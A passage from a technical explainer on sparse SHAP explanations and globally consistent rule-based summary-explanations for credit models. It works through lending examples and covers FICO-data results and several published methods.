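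With three features, every set in the sum has a weight of 1/3. For the firm just over five, the usual scores of (3/4, 1/4, 0) have a weighted squared error of 1/12, because no list of three numbers can reproduce an interaction. If we allow only one non-zero score and keep the condition on the total, the best list is (1, 0, 0), with an error of 1/6. For the younger firm, the best list is (0, 1, 0). Like a very narrow kernel, the limit gives each firm fewer non-zero scores but doubles the difference between the two firms' scores.

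Most software uses a simpler method and displays only the $k$ largest scores. For these firms, with $k=1$, the lists are "record 3/4" and "collateral 3/4". Omitting the other scores breaks the efficiency axiom unless the display includes their sum. It also breaks additivity. If one model's scores are (0.3, 0.2) and another's are (0, 0.2), their top scores are 0.3 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second, but the combined model's top score is 0.4 for the second feature. Symmetry fails when two features have equal scores and only one fits in the list. The null-player axiom still holds, since a score of zero stays zero.

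### An L1 penalty

An L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_j|\phi_j|$ to the fitting error, so a score stays non-zero only if it improves the fit enough to offset its penalty. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more scores become exactly zero. Some software applies this penalty by default. The chemistry study *Explaining reaction coordinates of alanine dipeptide isomerization obtained from deep neural networks* (2022) used a version of KernelSHAP that set its regularisation strength with the Akaike information criterion, which weighs the fit against the number of terms.

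In the lending model, the penalty has no effect as long as the scores must add up to 1. Any list of non-negative scores with that total has the same penalty, so the solution remains (3/4, 1/4, 0) however large $\lambda$ is. Without the condition on the total, the penalty lowers both non-zero scores at the same rate. When $\lambda$ reaches 2/3, the collateral's score is zero, but the record's score has fallen from 3/4 to 1/2, so the sparse list accounts for only half of the prediction.

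Jialai She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, objects to this shrinkage and adds that users cannot know in advance how many non-zero scores a given $\lambda$ will leave. The penalty may also pick the wrong features when several are correlated. Refitting the non-zero scores with the condition on the total corrects the shrinkage but adds a second step.

The penalised fit loses efficiency and additivity. It keeps symmetry if it uses every feature set, because its solution is unique and so must treat interchangeable features alike. Without the condition on the total, the fit can also violate the null-player axiom, even without a penalty. Suppose the output is 1 when at least one of two features is known and 0 otherwise, and the model ignores a third. The Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2, 0), but the unconstrained fit gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.2).

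### Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression

*Beyond Additivity* (December 2025) presents an alternative, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR), which directly limits the number of non-zero scores and also changes the scale on which they add up.

The change of scale is for cases where a set is worth much more or less than the sum of its members. Suppose a set is worth as much as its best member, and three features are worth 1, 2 and 3 by themselves. Together they are worth 3, not 6. If we raise the worths to the tenth power before adding them and take the tenth root of the total, we get 3.005, so on the new scale the features are almost perfectly additive. SISR learns such a transformation $T$ from the data and requires only that it be increasing:

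$$\min_{T,\gamma}\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(T(v(S))-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\Bigr)^2$$

Here $v(S)$ is the value of the set $S$ minus that of the empty set, and $\gamma_j$ is the transformed score of feature $j$. At most $s$ of these scores may differ from zero, and their squares must add up to 1. Without the condition on the squares, setting every score to zero would give a perfect fit.

The algorithm alternates between the scores and the transformation:

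1. Compute the set values and use them, multiplied by a constant, as the first guess for the transformed values.
2. Keep the transformed values fixed and move the scores a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Keep the $s$ largest in absolute size, set the others to zero and rescale the list so that its squares add up to 1. Repeat until the scores settle.
3. Keep the scores fixed and add them up for each set. Sort the sets by their original values and find the non-decreasing sequence closest to these sums. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this by averaging neighbouring values whenever they are in the wrong order.
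4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. If necessary, reverse the transformation to return the scores to the original scale.

She proves that step 2 never increases the error, whatever the starting point. The proof does not show that the final list is the best possible.

In simulations with three relevant features, SISR found all three when the noise was low to moderate, even with 25 features in total. At the highest noise level, it found 81% of the relevant features with 10 features in total and 62% with 25. These rates don't count irrelevant features that SISR also selected, and it could select more than three features.

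The tests on real data compare different measures of a set's worth. In a credit risk model with 20 features, the length of time at the current address had a negative Shapley value, which grew almost fourfold in size when the measure changed from ordinary to risk-averse. SISR scored the feature near zero under both measures. In the Boston housing data, a similar change made distance to employment centres the leading feature by Shapley value but hardly affected SISR's results. SISR is stable here largely because each pair of measures puts the sets in the same order, and its isotonic step uses only that order.

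A prostate cancer example is harder to judge. The usual calculation gave one feature, invasion of the seminal vesicles, more than 10% of the total importance, while SISR gave it almost none. She sides with SISR because the feature had a p-value of 0.6 in the full regression. But that p-value tests whether the feature adds anything once all the others are known, while a Shapley value also credits it for what it contributes when some or all of them are unknown.

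All these results measure a feature's importance to a whole model, not its score for one prediction. The algorithm could be run on a single applicant's set values, but nobody appears to have tested it that way, and the scores would be hard to interpret. They add up to the prediction minus the average only approximately, and only on the transformed scale. If $T$ squares its input, scores of 3 and 4 correspond to a total of 5. The rescaling in step 2 also gives every list the same length, so the transformed scores alone don't show how far a prediction is from the average. SISR therefore gives up efficiency on the original scale. It also gives up additivity, because each model gets its own transformation, and symmetry when only one place is left for two interchangeable features. *Beyond Additivity* contains no proof that a null player always scores zero.

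### Near ties at the cut-off

Even if two neighbours have almost identical SHAP scores, their short lists can differ a lot. Suppose applicants A and B have the same score for debt, and their scores for income and age are nearly tied. The scores in this made-up example are for debt, income and age, in that order:

| Method | Applicant A | Applicant B | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | (0.30, 0.11, 0.10) | (0.30, 0.10, 0.11) | 0.014 | 0.51 |
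| Top two | (0.30, 0.11, 0) | (0.30, 0, 0.11) | 0.156 | 0.41 |
| Top two, refitted to the full total | (0.35, 0.16, 0) | (0.35, 0, 0.16) | 0.226 | 0.51 |
| Every score reduced by 0.10 | (0.20, 0.01, 0) | (0.20, 0, 0.01) | 0.014 | 0.21 |

Keeping only the top two scores makes the distance between the explanations 11 times as large. A reads that income mattered and age didn't, and B reads the reverse. Assuming an additive model, refitting the scores increases the distance further because it divides the missing 0.10 equally between the two that remain. If income and age were even closer to tied, the full lists would be almost the same, but the short ones would be as far apart as before. A top-two list therefore has no Lipschitz constant, even for a linear model, whose ordinary SHAP scores always change smoothly.

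The last row shows a simplified L1 penalty, which subtracts the same amount from every score. A feature's score is therefore already close to zero when it drops out, and the lists change gradually. The shrinkage that She criticises prevents the jump, but it also makes the total 0.21 instead of 0.51. Refitting the scores to restore the total would bring the jump back. SISR also has the jump, since it keeps the largest scores and sets the others to zero.

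Near ties are more likely in long lists, where many small scores lie close together. Sampling noise alone can then change which scores are selected, as it did in the heart-rhythm explanations limited to ten scores.

A lender could avoid the jump between A and B by choosing the features for both together and showing debt, income and age to each, which adds one score to each list. Choosing one short list for all applicants would make every explanation show the same features, but it can leave out features that matter for some applicants. In the lending model, a common one-feature list would omit the mark that decides one of the two firms' predictions.

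## Credit decisions explained by rules that past cases cannot contradict

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan and cites her short credit history. She then meets someone with an even shorter history who got a loan under the same model. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) consider such a contradiction arguably the most serious mistake in explaining models. SHAP explanations can lead to it too, because a large negative score for credit history doesn't mean that the model refuses everyone with a short history.

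*Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* replaces SHAP scores with a rule, such as "the model predicts default for all 500 people with less than five years of credit history". A rule is accepted only if none of the model's past predictions contradicts it. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2023), but the figures below come from the 2019 version.

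### What counts as a consistent rule

A rule consists of a prediction and one or more conditions, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. Rudin and Shaposhnik call it a globally consistent summary-explanation if it meets three requirements:

- Relevance: the applicant meets every condition, and the rule's prediction is the one the model made for the applicant.
- Global consistency: the model made the same prediction for every past case that meets the conditions.
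- Interpretability: the rule is simple enough for the people who use it to understand.

A rule's complexity is its number of conditions, and its support is the number of past cases that meet them. A good rule has low complexity and high support.

The minimal sets in the 5G study guarantee the prediction for every possible input that shares the set's exact values. A consistent rule has been checked only against recorded cases, but its conditions are ranges, so it can apply to many people. Finding consistent rules also requires only a table of past cases and their predictions, not the model itself.

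### Finding a rule by excluding cases

The search starts with the past cases that got the opposite prediction. Each must fail at least one of the rule's conditions, or it would contradict the rule. Finding the fewest conditions that exclude all these cases is a minimum set cover problem.

Here are six invented applicants, and A wants an explanation:

| Applicant | Credit history | Credit limit used | Late payments last year | Prediction |
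|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | 80% | 1 | Refuse |
| B | 3 years | 20% | 0 | Accept |
| C | 12 years | 85% | 0 | Accept |
| D | 9 years | 30% | 2 | Accept |
| E | 2 years | 90% | 0 | Refuse |
| F | 5 years | 75% | 0 | Refuse |

To keep the example short, we allow only conditions that could count against an applicant. With A's own values as thresholds, there are three:

| Condition | Accepted applicants it excludes |
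|---|---|
| At most 4 years of history | C and D |
| At least 80% of the limit used | B and D |
| At least 1 late payment | B and C |

A short credit history is not enough by itself, because B has an even shorter one and was accepted. No other single condition excludes all three accepted applicants either, but any two do. In general, let $b_p$ be 1 if the rule includes condition $p$ and 0 if it doesn't. The shortest rule solves

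$$\min\sum_p b_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{p\,:\,i\text{ fails }p} b_p\ge 1$$

for every past case $i$ with the opposite prediction.

A's own values are the strictest thresholds that A still meets, so they exclude as many cases as possible. Rudin and Shaposhnik prove that using them never makes the shortest rule longer. Their algorithm then loosens the thresholds to increase support. The first two conditions together cover A and E, and loosening them to 5 years and 75% adds F. The other two pairs cover only A, even when loosened as far as possible without covering an accepted applicant. The best rule is therefore "at most 5 years of history and at least 75% of the limit used", with a support of three.

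Finding the shortest rule is a minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard. A faster method repeatedly picks the condition that excludes the most remaining cases, but the resulting rule may not be the shortest.

### Results on the FICO data

FICO, a credit-scoring company, published data on home-equity credit applications for a 2018 competition in explainable machine learning. Rudin and Shaposhnik used 9,871 applications with 23 features and trained eight kinds of models, including logistic regression and random forests. They generated 394,940 rules, some using features split into yes-or-no conditions and others using the original continuous values.

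| | Yes-or-no conditions | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of conditions | Under 3 | 2.14 |
| Average support | 778 | 1,020 |
| Support exceeded by 90% of rules | 17 | 29 |
| Time per rule | Usually under 15 seconds for the shortest rule; limit of 60 seconds for the others | Under 30 seconds |

These rules are much shorter than a SHAP list for 23 features could be. But the averages don't show how widely support varies between rules. About a tenth of the continuous rules cover 29 people or fewer.

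Chen, Lin and colleagues, including Rudin and Shaposhnik, measured the trade-off between length and support on the same data in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018).

| Type of rule | Average number of conditions | Rules covering fewer than 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Same length, greatest support | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| Up to one extra condition | 3.6 | 1.2% |
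| Up to two extra conditions | 4.4 | 0.2% |

One rule covers 700 people, all with an external risk estimate of at most 63 and a revolving-credit burden of at least 73. The model predicted a high risk of default for every one of them. For unusual applicants, the interactive tool first looks for a rule with a support above 10, then lowers the minimum to 5. If it still finds nothing, it shows an error message, whereas SHAP would give these applicants a list of scores.

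### Allowing a few exceptions

A single past case with the opposite prediction can disqualify an otherwise useful rule. *Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires only that at least a share $q$ of the covered cases agree with the rule. With $q=0.85$, up to 15% of those cases may contradict it.

On samples of 1,000 FICO cases, this raised the average support from about 30 to 156, but it also raised the average solution time from 101 seconds to about 40 minutes. With 4,000 cases, the solver exceeded its two-hour limit. Peng and colleagues propose a shortcut that solves 40 small problems, each with 100 cases and a quarter of the conditions, and picks the best result. It takes about four seconds for any of the sample sizes they tested. On 10,000 cases, though, the average agreement was 77%, below the target of 85%.

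*An Improved Summary–Explanation Method for Promoting Trust Through Greater Support* (2025) compares two rules for one applicant. The fully consistent rule covers 88 people, while a rule with 82% agreement covers 2,114. The second rule draws on far more cases, but about 380 people who meet its conditions have the opposite outcome. Each of them could make the complaint that Rudin and Shaposhnik set out to prevent. The bank can defend this rule only if it also reports the 82% agreement rate.

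Peng and colleagues assume that people will accept small inconsistencies in return for greater support. Their experiments measure support, agreement and computing time, but do not test whether people trust the rules more.

### Keeping the prediction with high probability

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, also allow exceptions, but start from probabilities. For a set $S$ of known features, they define the same-decision probability as

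$$\mathrm{SDP}_S(x)=P\bigl(f(X)=f(x)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr)$$

where $f$ returns a class. It is the probability that a random case with the same values for the features in $S$ also gets the same prediction. If the model predicts a number, the prediction only has to be close.

A set is a sufficient explanation if this probability is at least $\pi$ and no smaller set inside it also reaches $\pi$. Amoukou and Brunel suggest setting $\pi$ to 0.9. Several sets may qualify, and they call the ones with the fewest features minimal.

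As with conditional SHAP, there may be no exact matches for the known values, so Amoukou and Brunel use a random forest to find approximate ones. When a case reaches a split on a feature outside $S$, it follows both branches, so it can end up in several leaves of the same tree. Training cases that end up in all the same leaves count as matches, and the estimate is the weighted share of these matches that have the same prediction. Amoukou and Brunel prove that the estimate approaches the true probability as the data grow, under certain conditions on the forest and the data. To save time, they search only the 1,024 possible sets of the ten features the forest splits on most, so a relevant feature outside those ten can't appear in an explanation.

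One test compared sufficient explanations with SHAP on a model with 100 features. The model returns $x_1+x_2$ or $x_3+x_4$, depending on the sign of $x_5$, so only three features are relevant to each case. Sufficient explanations found 99% of the relevant features, and only 2% of the features they selected were irrelevant. SHAP's top three features included 73% of the relevant ones. The test favours a method that looks for complete sets, since SHAP isn't designed to pick out the three features in use. But a reader who takes the top three SHAP features as the model's reasons would miss some relevant features and include irrelevant ones instead.

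Amoukou and Brunel also turn sufficient sets into rules by finding the largest range of values that keeps the probability above $\pi$. They tested the stability of these rules on three datasets by making 50 copies of each of 100 cases, with changes too small to alter the prediction. Their method gave each case and its copies 1.1 to 1.5 different rules on average, while Anchors, an older rule-based method that relies on random sampling, gave 7 to 14. On one dataset, Anchors gave about seven different rules even when the input didn't change. The test didn't include SHAP.

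Rules are less useful when the model predicts a number. For one case in the 100-feature model, the rule required $x_5$ to be positive, $x_3$ to lie between −3.67 and −3.58, and $x_4$ to lie between −4.45 and −4.06. Given how the data were generated, fewer than one case in 10,000 would meet all three conditions.

### One rule for both lending firms

The two firms from the worked example have conflicting SHAP scores, but the short rule "$x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$" covers both, so their owners get the same explanation. The rule is correct because two good marks lead to a prediction of 1 at any age.

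However, other rules are just as short. With $g$ as a sharp step, the same-decision probabilities are:

| Known features | Firm just over five | Firm just under five |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Collateral | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Age | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Record and collateral | 1 | 1 |
| Record and age | 1 | 1/2 |
| Collateral and age | 1/2 | 1 |

With $\pi=0.9$, each firm's minimal explanations are the two pairs with a probability of 1. As with VoTE-XAI, the owners get different reasons if, for both firms, the software picks the pair that includes age. The same can happen with Rudin and Shaposhnik's method, because each rule for these pairs has two conditions and would cover about a quarter of past firms.

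Amoukou and Brunel summarise multiple explanations by reporting how often each feature appears in them. For record, collateral and age, this gives (1, 1/2, 1/2) for the older firm and (1/2, 1, 1/2) for the younger one. The values for record and collateral each differ by 1/2 between the firms, the same difference as under SHAP, and neither list contains a zero.

Lowering $\pi$ to 0.7 makes either a good payment record or good collateral sufficient by itself. This shortens the explanation further, but the younger firm could be told that its payment record explains the prediction even though changing the record would have no effect.

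Reusing rules is a better way to avoid the conflict. Rudin and Shaposhnik suggest saving computing time by applying a rule found for one case to every other case it covers. If the lender has already stored "good record and good collateral", it can give that rule to both firms. It could also search for a shared rule whenever two neighbours have the same prediction. But a shared rule may need more conditions than each neighbour's own shortest rule, which would make the explanations longer.

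The shared rule applies only while both marks are good, so it doesn't show what would happen if the payment record turned bad, which the owners may want to know. The older firm's prediction would then fall from 1 to −1, while the younger firm's would stay at 1. The rule also gives no size for either feature's effect. SHAP scores do have sizes, and in this case the older firm's larger score for its payment record correctly reflects the greater effect.

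A refused applicant also can't learn from a rule how to get accepted, since someone who no longer meets its conditions may still be refused for another reason. Rudin and Shaposhnik suggest adding a second rule that describes people with the opposite prediction. An applicant could then see, for example, that the model accepted everyone with a longer history and a lower balance.

A consistent rule also doesn't have to name the features the model uses. Rudin and Shaposhnik point out that race can summarise the predictions of a criminal-risk model that doesn't use race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history. They chose the term "summary-explanation" to avoid implying that the rule describes the model's calculation.

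### New cases can break the rule

A rule that is consistent with all past cases can still fail on the next one. In the table of six applicants, the rule for A could also be "at most 9 years of history and at least 75% of the limit used", which covers the same three people and has no exceptions. A consistent rule for C's acceptance is "at least 9 years of history". A new applicant with exactly 9 years of history and 80% of the limit used meets both rules, but the model can make only one prediction, so one of the rules must fail.

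A rule is less likely to fail on new cases when more past cases support it. If a bank fixed a rule in advance and then found no exceptions among 29 cases, it could be 95% confident that the true exception rate was below about 10%. With 1,020 cases, the limit would be about 0.3%. These limits are too low for the rules here, because the algorithm searches the data for rules without exceptions.

Peng and colleagues found rules with no exceptions in samples of 1,000 cases and tested them on all 10,000. The rules chosen for greatest support averaged a support of about 30 in the samples, but their agreement fell to 79% on the full data. For the shortest rules, it fell to 75%. The researchers appear to have used the labels in the FICO data, which record whether people repaid. Repayment is harder to predict than a model's output, so rules about the model would probably have fewer exceptions. Still,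 a bank should test its rules on cases it didn't use to find them, and test them again whenever it retrains the model.

### Local rules that contradict each other

Many rule-based explainers check only the neighbourhood of one case. *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) studies what happens when these neighbourhoods overlap. A rule that is accurate around one case may cover a neighbour whose own rule gives the opposite prediction.

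To measure this, let $C_i$ and $C_j$ be the cases that two rules cover, and let $N$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of the explained case. Two rules contradict each other if they predict different classes and

$$\frac{|C_i\cap C_j\cap N|}{|(C_i\cup C_j)\cap N|}\ge\tau$$

With $\tau=0.01$, as in the main experiments, an overlap of 1% is enough. The paper's conflict score multiplies this overlap by a weight that depends partly on how many features the rules share, then averages the result over the neighbours' rules. Pairs that don't contradict each other count as zero.

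To reduce a conflict between two rules, Bobek and Mozolewski find the single split that best separates the two classes among the cases both rules cover. They add this split as a condition to the rule that is too general, as long as the rule still covers the case it explains. The added condition can make the rule longer and therefore less sparse.

On six datasets, the conflict score fell by only 10.6% on average, and the rules' accuracy hardly changed. In an application to coal-mining machinery, the conflict score fell by 69% and the accuracy measure rose by 15%. There, the researchers also had rules written by experts. They left those unchanged and narrowed only the automatically generated rules that contradicted the experts' rules.

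Each of Rudin and Shaposhnik's rules must match the model's prediction for every past case in the dataset that the rule covers. The model made only one prediction per case, so two rules can't contradict each other on a past case. Checking the whole dataset prevents these conflicts, while Bobek and Mozolewski's repair only reduces them. But the check also rejects rules that hold locally and fail elsewhere, so some applicants may need a longer rule or one with less support.

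### Using an interpretable model from the start

Rudin and Shaposhnik present interpretable models as another way to avoid misleading explanations, and they expect their rules to serve lenders as summaries of such models. Chen, Lin and colleagues built an interpretable model for the FICO data that divides the 23 features into ten groups of one to four related features, such as those about late payments.

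Each feature earns points according to the range its value falls in. For example, an external risk estimate below 63 earns 1.799 points. The model adds up the points within each of ten groups of features and converts each total into a probability of default. It then combines the ten probabilities into a final one. For many features, the researchers also required the predicted risk to only rise or only fall as the value increases. In their tests, the model was as accurate as other common methods.

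Chen, Lin and colleagues show the whole calculation on screen, so an applicant can see what would happen if a value changed. The model's structure also limits conflict between SHAP scores. The model adds ten separate group terms before converting the sum to a probability, so features interact only within their own group. If SHAP explains this sum, changing one feature can affect the scores of at most three others. The scores can still jump when a value crosses a range boundary, but the applicant can see that boundary in the points table.

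The FICO data are well suited to this approach because they have only 23 features, each with a clear meaning. All eight kinds of models Rudin and Shaposhnik tested had average accuracies between 70.7% and 72.6%, so a lender would lose little accuracy by choosing a simpler one. A mobile-network monitor with 478 features would be harder to make readable.

Lenders may also have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. Chen, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may serve FICO's customers better than FICO itself. A lender that won't publish its model can still share rules, since these reveal only some of its past predictions. The lending model would be easy to publish, because one sentence can describe it. Both owners could then see which mark matters to them and why the answer changes when the firm turns five.
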